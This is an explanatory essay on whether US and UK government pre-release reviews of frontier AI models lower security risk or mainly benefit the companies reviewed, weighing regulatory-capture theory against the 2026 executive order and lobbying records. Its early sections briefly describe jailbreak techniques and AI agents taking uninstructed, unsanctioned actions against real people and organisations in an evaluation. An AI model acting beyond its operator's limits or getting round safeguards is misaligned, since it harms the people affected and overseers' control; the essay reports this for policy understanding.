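# Do government pre-release reviews of AI models reduce security risk, or mainly serve the companies reviewed?

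## What government pre-release reviews are and what is disputed

In a government pre-release review, which official documents also call pre-deployment evaluation, a public body tests an AI model before its developer releases it. In the United States, the main reviewer has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the government's science and technology department. Developers submit models voluntarily in both countries, and neither body can license a model or forbid its release.

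The tests concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Such a model can draft a contract, debug a program or explain a chemical reaction. Nobody can list in advance everything it might do, so testers choose a few dangers and look for those. Cars are easier to test. Garance Burke of the Associated Press, in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, compared the reviews with US crash tests, in which government researchers run cars into walls, publish the data and use the results to set national standards. AI reviewers have no comparable standard procedure, and they share much of what they find only with the company.

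### What the reviewers look for

Most of the tests examine how a model could help someone who intends harm. In cybersecurity, the worry is that a model could find an unknown flaw in widely used software, write code to exploit it, and carry out a multi-step intrusion with little human help. Defenders want the same skill so they can find and patch the flaw first, and a good deal of US policy since June 2026 is shaped by this dual use. For biological and chemical weapons, testers try to determine whether a model gives someone without specialist training more help than a textbook or search engine would, such as by explaining why a procedure keeps failing or which of several routes is practical.

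An AI agent, a model that takes actions through software tools, can also cause harm that no user asked for. NIST and two US security agencies defined this danger in guidance of October 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies use the term "control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. Making unauthorised payments or contacting strangers unprompted is a control incident. If an agent obeys commands that an outsider hid in a web page, the agencies count the act as instructed and treat it as an ordinary security failure. UK AISI encountered the problem when agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

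The two governments focus on slightly different dangers. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the ability to act as an agent, and the strength of safeguards. The American unit's mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The examples don't include agents that exceed their instructions, although the unit helped write the October guidance on them.

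Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to prevent misuse of a model. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, use filters to scan its inputs and outputs, and monitor for accounts that keep trying to misuse it. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what the safeguards should prevent, such as a harmful request presented as fiction or split into parts that look harmless separately.

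A reviewer can test a model without its safeguards, to see what it is able to do, or with them, to see how much effort a jailbreak takes. People often confuse the two tests, but their results call for different responses. A developer can try to patch a particular jailbreak before release. A dangerous ability in the underlying model is much harder to remove, so the developer usually has to strengthen the safeguards, limit who gets access or hold the model back. Finding that a model is highly capable at cyber attack does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong, and a model that resists jailbreaks in testing may still have dangerous abilities.

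### A review from notice to release

Suppose a developer expects to release a new model in two months. NIST's announcements and the executive order of June 2026 show roughly what steps a review would follow, although the US administration did not disclose the terms of its 2026 agreements with companies, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

The company first tells the reviewer that a model is coming. The two sides then agree on which version the testers will get, how long they will have it, what documents they will receive and what confidentiality terms will apply. The choice of version matters because developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so the version tested may differ slightly from the one customers get.

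According to NIST's 5 May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the models can do. Specialists from other agencies may join the work through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Testers can give a model large sets of questions with known answers, set it tasks in a simulated computer network, or have specialists spend days trying to break its safeguards by hand. Because a score means little by itself, they compare it with the scores of earlier models and with what people can do using tools already available.

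The findings then go to the company in private. NIST describes the purpose as information-sharing that drives "voluntary product improvements". Changes are indeed voluntary, so the company may fix what the testers found, narrow the release, postpone it or release the model unchanged. NIST says the reviews are also meant to help officials understand what the models can do. A review could therefore be of some use to the government even if the company changes nothing, for instance if it leads officials to warn the operators of power grids or hospitals about what a forthcoming model can do.

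When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which is its own safety report on the model, and may mention the government's tests there. The government may publish its own account, a summary, or nothing. CAISI's agreements also cover assessment after release.

### From Bletchley to the agreements of 2026

The arrangement dates from November 2023, when the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Leading developers and a group of governments made a non-binding agreement there that governments should take part in testing frontier models before and after release. At the time of the summit, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute and the US government announced its own institute within NIST.

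The American institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. By the end of that year, the American and British institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude. UK AISI published the o1 evaluation on 18 December.

Both institutes then changed their names. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" on 14 February 2025. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which stayed inside NIST and became, in the department's words, "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented this as the same core mission under a new name. That may be right, but such a body both serves the industry and tests its products, and this double role is a fair part of the dispute. TechRadar's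 *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that a presidential order of late September 2026 directed agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". By mid-October CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Most records of its reviews use the older initials.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that it had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

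In the same announcement, NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. This figure probably covers more than pre-release reviews, although people quote it as a count of them. It comes directly after a sentence about evaluation before release, assessment after release and other research, and NIST gives no breakdown. CAISI also assesses Chinese models such as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released for anyone to download.

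### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 the White House was considering an order that would have required government approval before AI models could be deployed. President Trump signed a milder order on 2 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order's premise as being that AI is both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), follows that division fairly closely.

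Under Section 2, agencies must give priority to protecting federal systems, help bodies such as rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools (including covered frontier models, where appropriate), and form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates patches. This is relevant to reviews because defenders with early access to a model could use it to find flaws before attackers have it, which could lower risk even if the model itself doesn't change.

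Under section 3, three parts of government had 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of War's signals intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Section 3(a) has them develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. He consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and others in the Department of War, but does not need their agreement.

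The Commerce Department is not on that list. It has a consulting role in section 3 as a whole, through the director of NIST. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, counts the addition of this role as one of two notable changes from the May draft. The order does not name CAISI, which had already completed its 40 evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House at the time over who should review the most powerful models.

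Section 3(b) provides for a voluntary framework, which the agencies design with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model. It can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners", the organisations that will use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The developer can work with the government to choose those partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, according to BGR, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

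The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer who offers the government three days has complied. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which could be an afternoon or two months before the public release, since the order sets no interval between the two. A statement that the government had "30 days before release" therefore leaves unclear which release is meant and how many days the testers actually had.

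Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits what agencies may do under this order but does not bind Congress. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal authority unchanged, which would include the export controls that the government turned to in June 2026. TechTarget doubted whether the review would be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies or are bidding for contracts. That doubt seems reasonable, though such pressure would leave little written evidence.

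The threshold depends only on cyber capability. A model that gave unusual help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model, and its review would depend on the company's agreement with CAISI. Under section 3, officials can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the section does not specify what happens if the government finds a covered model dangerous.

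### The position in December 2026

The American reviews were still voluntary in early December 2026. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had finalised the framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or the starting date. In November, Burke reported that CAISI had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart.

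One of several efforts to change the system was the Super Intelligence Force, which the president created under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave 120 days to recommend a federal response. It started work in mid-October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), so its recommendations should come in early 2027 unless the White House extends its term.

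Six companies had signed a voluntary accord on policing themselves. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety and to put minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies choose and pay these auditors, unlike government reviewers, and the audits may crowd out government review. In Burke's story, Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role government testing plays once the largest companies have their own evaluators.

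In Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, which would make review compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* sets out the terms. Developers would give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information on its training and safety tests, before first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by 30, to examine chemical, biological, radiological and cyber risks. A company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer opposes relying on outside testers, arguing that they lack the capacity and the security clearances. The bill was in committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless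 it passes first.

### Two claims that can both be true

Supporters of pre-release reviews claim that they lower security risk, because testers with government knowledge find dangerous flaws while there is still time to act. Critics claim that reviews benefit the companies, which gain official approval, a say in the rules and an advantage over rivals. Both claims can be true, though people often argue as if one refuted the other. A company can submit a model, learn of a serious jailbreak, fix it, and then advertise that the government tested the product. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* mentions both kinds of benefit in one sentence, saying that work with the two governments helps to manage national security risks in ways that build public trust in AI. Whether reviews *mainly* serve the companies depends on how large each effect is,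 and judging that requires defining some terms.

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees at the public's expense. The harm to the public is the hard part to show. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which might be because it wants a friendly reviewer, a competent one, or both. Contact between a company and its reviewer does not prove capture, because nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation.

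A company uses a review as reputational cover when it answers criticism or reassures customers by pointing out that the review took place, whatever the review found. It can do this even if the reviewer did nothing wrong, and whether the testing was excellent or took only an afternoon.

The marginal effect of a review is the change it makes beyond what the company and other testers would have found and fixed anyway. If government testers report five jailbreaks and the company's staff had already logged four of them, the review adds one, and only if the company fixes it. The effect can be larger than the findings suggest, because a company that expects outside testers may prepare more carefully. It can also be negative, if a favourable review makes the company or its customers less careful. Estimating the effect requires knowing what would have happened without the review, which nobody can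 observe. This is the main reason the number of evaluations is weak evidence of their effect.

A substantive review is one that could find a serious flaw and would change what happens if it did. An endorsement is a review whose result would be much the same whether or not the model was dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is dangerous and that a reviewer reports favourably on 95% of safe models and 90% of dangerous ones. By Bayes' rule, a favourably reviewed model then has about a 9.5% chance of being dangerous, barely below the initial 10%. If the reviewer reports favourably on only 20% of dangerous models, the chance falls to about 2.3%, though a company could issue the same press release in both cases.

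Some reviews are neither substantive nor endorsements. For example, testers may find a serious flaw and report it accurately to a company that releases the model unchanged, while the government says nothing publicly. Such a review is not an endorsement, because its result depended on the danger.

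## What the companies stand to gain, and whether they shaped the rules

The charge that pre-release reviews mainly serve the companies draws on an old argument in economics. In 1971 George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which officials design and run mainly for the industry's benefit. Readers have associated the article with "regulatory capture" ever since, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

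### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

Stigler listed four things that firms want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. He expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, because firms have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. Rules with a respectable public purpose can also protect an industry from substitutes. In the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

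Voluntary review makes little use of coercion, which in Stigler's account is the one power the state has that no firm has. A developer that skips the American review can still sell its model, so the review can't keep a rival out as a trucking licence could. Companies that take part get less tangible benefits, such as an official's good opinion or a say in how the rules develop. Stigler's theory would fit much better if Congress made review compulsory, or if officials punished companies that declined.

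Many of Stigler's followers worked backwards from results: if a rule helped large firms, they inferred that large firms had procured it. But every rule leaves somebody better off, as the economist Roger Noll observed, so a search for winners nearly always succeeds. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore ask for three things from anyone who alleges capture:

- an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
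- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- evidence that the industry acted, with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move

Carpenter and Moss use a letter from 1892 to illustrate the difference between suspecting that an industry has captured its regulator and proving it. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission supervising the railways satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal". Writers have quoted the letter for decades as evidence that the railways had captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested observer expected to happen. A similar letter from an AI executive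 wouldn't prove how the reviewer had behaved either.

This test is very hard to meet. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book in the New Rambler Review, notes that its editors, Carpenter and Moss, admit that perhaps no case meets it without controversy. They think the closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which by Stigler's account had not let in one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real capture because they think loose accusations are the more common error. Failing to prove capture by this test therefore does not show that a reviewer is independent.

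Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces a rule's public benefit, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or entirely replaced. Firms can also capture regulation by getting rules weakened or removed, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture". They think most recent complaints are of this type.

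Applying the test to model reviews requires some view of the public interest. Writing in ProMarket, an online publication on economics and regulation, Carpenter suggested inferring it from statutes Congress has passed. That doesn't help much here, because the June 2026 executive order invokes no statute, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026). A workable substitute is that reviews should find serious flaws in powerful models and get them fixed before release, without causing more delay or lost competition than the security gain justifies. Someone who thinks slower American innovation is the greater danger would weigh these effects differently and might reach different conclusions from the same record.

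### What policy experts saw in 2024

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for regulatory capture before most of the present system existed. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. They gave the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI at the time.

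| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and measures officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, computing power and posts | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical or social prestige | 7 |
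| Media capture | Influence over news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Political money and favours | 4 |

Agenda-setting probably matters most for model reviews. One former congressional staffer told the team that companies prefer to fight over technical details, where they know far more than officials do. Companies can also set the agenda by influencing how safety is measured. A developer could persuade testers to measure something its model happens to do well on, and the result could then favor the developer even if every later step was honest.

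Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI reflected capture at that point, although many disliked how much influence the industry had. They worried mainly about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and two of those doubted it. One said that talk of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The other thought that companies had no market position to defend because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully, a reason specific to early 2024. The third, the former staffer, disagreed, saying that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do because their competitors would then have to pay to catch up.

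These counts show how many interviews named a channel as important, not how often the channel worked. The interviews also took place before the American institute signed its first testing agreements. A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), has a similar limit. Birhane, Angius and colleagues coded 100 news articles against a list of 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances, often alongside the claim that regulation stifles innovation. They state that they did not try to quantify the extent of capture. Both studies are more useful as lists of things to check than as evidence about any particular review.

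### Federal testing in exchange for relief from state law

The clearest documents on what a company wanted from federal review come from OpenAI. In March 2025, it sent proposals to the White House science office that put federal testing in a section headed "Preemption", which means overriding state law with federal law (OpenAI, 2025). Under the proposals, companies would work with the government voluntarily, partly through testing at federal agencies' secure sites. In return, they would get relief from state AI bills, of which OpenAI counted 781 that year. They would also get an easier path to government contracts, protection for the information they shared, and protection from liability, including under state rules on frontier model security.

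Lehane put it more bluntly in spoken remarks, saying that part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Just Security surveyed OpenAI's submission that month alongside those of Anthropic, Google and the Business Roundtable, and listed support for preempting state AI laws among their common themes.

In an August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The developer could instead "enter into a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal government agency". Under that wording, signing an agreement would be enough to comply, whatever the testers later found. OpenAI had been party to such an agreement since August 2024.

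There is a public-interest case for the exchange. OpenAI (2025) argued in a post accompanying the letter that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. One federal reviewer with access to classified intelligence could also plausibly test for weapons risks better than fifty states could. However, the exchange would have let companies replace a legal duty with a voluntary arrangement. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a Substack essay attacking the letter, objected that working with CAISI is not the same as complying with regulation, and noted that California's SB 53, then a bill, would require developers to publish their safety protocols.

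On Carpenter and Moss's test, the documents establish action and intent about as well as documents can, but not that policy changed. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that preemption takes an act of Congress, so CAISI could not have granted it. BGR's section-by-section summary of the June 2026 order contains nothing on state law. SB 53 became law, and *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* (Willing, 2026) described OpenAI that August as still seeking amendments to it, along with "compatible" state laws that might later form the basis of a national framework. So far, OpenAI appears to have attempted a bargain that it did not complete.

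Part of OpenAI's March proposal does resemble what happened next. The company suggested "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department, as a single "front door" to the federal government for AI companies. About three months later the institute became CAISI, with much the role OpenAI had proposed. The timing suggests that OpenAI may have influenced the change, but the administration had its own reasons to remake a body it had inherited from President Biden, and other companies and groups had made proposals too. Carpenter and Moss compare evidence of this kind to testimony that a father and son quarrelled days before the father's murder, which is a good reason to investigate the son but not enough to convict him.

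By June 2026 OpenAI was asking for stronger review. On the day the president signed the executive order, OpenAI published a nine-page paper on governing frontier AI. According to Just Security, the paper differed from the order in many details but also implied a network of trusted partners approved by the government. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company planned to press for mandatory evaluation of developers of advanced systems, because no single lab should make such decisions alone. A company that expected review to hurt its business would be unlikely to ask for this. OpenAI might ask because it thinks the danger is real, because it wants its rivals to face the same burden, or because it expects compulsory review anyway and wants to help write the rules. The request fits all three motives, so it is weak evidence for any one of them.

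### The cut from 90 days to 30

The signed order gave the government a shorter period of early access to models than the May 2026 draft, the clearest case of industry pressure changing the terms of review. Some in the industry had pressed for an even shorter window. President Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but refused hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. According to Just Security, press reports described the cut as critical to easing the industry's scepticism. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut "a minor win for the tech industry and its advocates".

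The rules shifted in the industry's favour, and people in the industry had sought the change. The accounts of this rely on unnamed officials and a lobbying firm, but they agree with each other. It is harder to show that the public lost by it. Cutting 60 days from the window would matter if testers needed that time to find serious flaws. But the window closes when the trusted partners get the model, so a 90-day window could have kept hospitals and utilities waiting up to two months longer for a tool they might use to find their own weaknesses. Whether the cut was corrosive capture or a sensible correction depends on how long good testing takes.

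The industry did not get everything it wanted. Cooksey said it still disliked that the government sets the standard for which models are covered and helps choose the partners, and that a voluntary system may later become mandatory. He thought Sacks may have won the battle over delay but "lost the war", since the president signed practically the same document.

Defenders of the companies can fairly ask why firms would lobby to shorten a review that served them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more broadly that technology companies have been remarkably unlikely in recent decades to lobby for rules that shut out competitors. It adds that hospitals, universities, lawyers, banks and others whose business AI threatens could also try to sway a central regulator. The lobbying over the review window is evidence against the idea that companies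 wanted a burdensome review as a barrier to competitors, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they wanted a light one. Olney advised the railways to keep the commission and make use of it, and a company taking that view today would also ask for fewer days of review.

### How reviews could keep rivals out

A review could limit competition even if nobody designed it to, most simply through fixed costs. The economist Sam Peltzman, who revised Stigler's theory, gives two examples in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large firms can afford it far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank banking rules of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman argues that a rule can improve health or safety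 on balance and still reduce competition.

Suppose, for illustration, that preparing a model for review costs $2 million in staff time, secure facilities and legal advice. That is 0.02% of a year's revenue for a company earning $10 billion, and 10% for a company earning $20 million. The smaller company can avoid the cost for now, because review is voluntary and the order concerns only models above a high cyber threshold, which few small developers could reach. This would change if large customers began to insist on a government review. It could also change if powerful models became cheaper to build while the threshold stayed fixed. According to OpenAI's 2025 submission, the price of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold a year. If training costs fell similarly, small developers would start to cross the threshold.

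Early access could give the trusted partners an advantage. A security company can use a two-month head start on a powerful model to build products around it, and a developer can use early access to reward good customers. Just Security points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long early access may last, so a model could in principle remain restricted to favoured partners indefinitely. The law firm A&O Shearman also noted the lack of criteria and advised companies to approach the agencies "proactively".

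Limiting access to a small group has a security purpose, since a model that finds software flaws is also useful to attackers. A developer also seems somewhat unlikely to restrict access indefinitely in ordinary commercial conditions, because it loses sales for as long as it holds back a model it has spent heavily on. Distortion is more likely in the choice of partners. A list made up mostly of operators of power grids, hospitals and widely used software would fit the stated purpose, but one full of the developer's largest customers would need more explanation.

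Incumbents can also gain by helping to write the rules. Just Security notes that the order has agencies design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. Developers know things about their models that officials do not, and for that reason Wei and colleagues call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how the same dependence makes regulatory capture easier, because policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from companies with a stake in the answer.

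Stigler observed that when politics decides who gets what, small firms often do better than their market share would predict, because they have votes and sympathetic legislators. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%. But small firms need access to the process to get this advantage. They probably have less access when the White House drafts an order and officials then negotiate a framework privately with developers than they would if Congress wrote a bill.

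In its 2025 proposal, OpenAI asked the government to work with start-ups as well as large companies, and to create a "sandbox" where start-ups could try things out under lighter rules. This is some evidence that OpenAI was not planning to exclude small developers. A company could make such a request for appearances, though, so the test would be whether any start-up was admitted to the sandbox.

### Borrowed legitimacy

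Just Security argues that the order offers leading AI companies legitimacy as well as barriers to entry. Even voluntary rules have effects, it says, so one should ask why companies sign up to them. In its account, leading firms have put billions of dollars into AI and want the government to protect their position. A joint process with the White House lets them "borrow the legitimacy of the state". They appear responsible while keeping competitors out, and their official standing as partners makes their lead look like a matter of public trust. On this account, a loose process run at officials' discretion may suit them better than detailed legislation, provided they are confident of their access to the officials.

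Carpenter and Moss describe an older form of the same benefit, similar to using a review as reputational cover. They write that once a regulatory body exists, a whole industry can point critics to it as proof that somebody is protecting the public.

The argument gives a believable motive but less evidence of intent. Just Security suggests that these incentives "perhaps" explain AI executives' muted reaction to the order, but muted reactions can have many causes. OpenAI's behaviour only partly fits the argument. When officials asked it that same month to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, Sam Altman publicly announced this as "Bad news" and said the company was working towards general availability as fast as it could. A company that wanted the government to control early access routinely would be unlikely to react that way, though it could dislike a delay and still value the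 official standing that comes with the process.

A company's gain from a review does not show that the public loses. A restaurant gains from a good hygiene rating, and diners gain too if the inspector checked the kitchen. The legitimacy a company gets from a government review harms the public if it makes customers or officials less careful, keeps out better or safer rivals, or heads off stronger rules that would have done more good. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Without that evidence, Carpenter and Moss's test would support at most a suspicion of weak capture.

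Accusations of regulatory capture can also serve the accuser's interests. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses its title as a name for the tactic of accusing others of capture to defeat regulation. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some corporate accusations that seem to serve the accuser. A developer or investor who opposes all review benefits if people believe that review only helps incumbents. The claim may still be right, but it helps to know what the speaker stands to gain from it.

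### When officials hold the advantage

Other critics worry that officials will gain too much power over the companies. Turner Loesel (2026) made this argument in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, published in May 2026, when the White House was considering review with government sign-off. He wrote that if a finished model needs only the government's approval before it can earn revenue, officials can extract concessions in return. The first condition might be protection against cyber weapons, but a later administration could ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. He cited China, where a requirement to register algorithms grew into a licensing system in which regulators also judge a model's ideology. Loesel recommended CAISI's voluntary testing instead.

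The order that followed was voluntary on paper, but ten days after the signing the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which led to their removal from public access. Two think tanks with different politics reached much the same conclusion about the result. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto licensing regime in which nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) agreed and warned that the system allowed favouritism. Without public rules, it argued, officials could secretly name only one political party a trusted partner before an election. They could also hold back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which the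 president's family had invested.

These were hypothetical cases, and both organisations relied largely on the same two events, the action against Anthropic and the limited launch of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress also conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Reporting from the time does suggest personal relationships mattered. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described company-specific interventions with few published standards, under which companies could have to deal with personalities and politics as much as policy. When Amazon had concerns about safety at Anthropic, its point of contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Whatever Amazon's motive, such a route lets one company's complaint about another reach the cabinet without going through a reviewer.

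Favouritism of this sort falls outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires pressure from the industry. It could be just as damaging to security, since a company that depends on an official's goodwill has less reason to care what the testers find. It is also compatible with the capture argument. If officials have wide discretion and publish no criteria, a company close to them can benefit while one that has quarrelled with them suffers. Just Security predicts that the process will strengthen both the White House and its favoured companies. Publishing the rules would help with both problems. Officials may have good reasons to keep the cyber benchmark classified, but those reasons apply much less to the criteria for choosing partners, the time limits, or a developer's right to appeal.

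### What to look up

Successive drafts, companies' written submissions and lobbying disclosures can help show who drafted the terms of a particular review. They may show whether wording appeared first in a company's proposal, whether anyone outside the industry commented, and whether officials kept provisions that the companies opposed. Staff moves between the company and the reviewer are also relevant, as is the source of the reviewer's funding. Much of this information is unavailable for the unpublished American framework of August 2026.

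What the company gets for taking part also matters. The benefit might be government contracts, relief from state law, protection from liability or a place in designing the next round of rules. If the company receives it on signing an agreement, as in OpenAI's request to California, the benefit gives it no reason to accept a hard test or fix what the testers find. A benefit that depends on fixing serious flaws gives the company some reason to do so.

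It also matters whether a small developer could have had the same review. Signs that it could include a public way to apply, published criteria, help with the costs and a record of small companies that have been reviewed. The five developers with announced CAISI agreements are all large companies, though that may only reflect who builds frontier models. There would be much stronger evidence that small developers are excluded if one with a model above the threshold asked for a review and couldn't get one.

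## Whether the reviewer is independent

A review with fair rules can still go wrong if the reviewer has reasons to please somebody. Four ties matter most: who pays the reviewer, who appoints and removes its head, where its staff come from and hope to work next, and what else the government asks it to do. These ties can bias a review without anyone being dishonest. A tester who hopes to join a developer may interpret unclear results in its favor, and a director who fears dismissal may delay a test that could embarrass the president. A reviewer can therefore be too close to its own government as well as to the companies.

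### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the reviewer comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 factories over two years.

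In the changed half, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could no longer choose a lenient one. The auditors got a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then back-checked the auditors' readings by repeating the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just under the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The improvement held when the researchers compared the same auditor's work under both systems, so it came from the incentives rather than from hiring better auditors. Factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21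 standard deviations on a combined measure, with most of the fall at the dirtiest plants. Because the researchers changed several things at once, nobody can say how much each one contributed.

CAISI and UK AISI are publicly funded, so they don't have the Gujarat auditors' conflict of interest in its direct form. In December 2026, six companies agreed to hire external auditors, who do have that conflict. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that claims about AI safety still depend entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. The Gujarat result is a good reason to trust a government reviewer more than an auditor hired by the company under review.

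Developers can, however, decline to send their next model, which gives them leverage similar to withholding a fee. A reviewer that relies on voluntary submissions is of little use without models to test, and its staff know it. It is very hard to tell from outside whether this has ever softened a finding at either institute, since the softening would happen in a private conversation about wording or severity.

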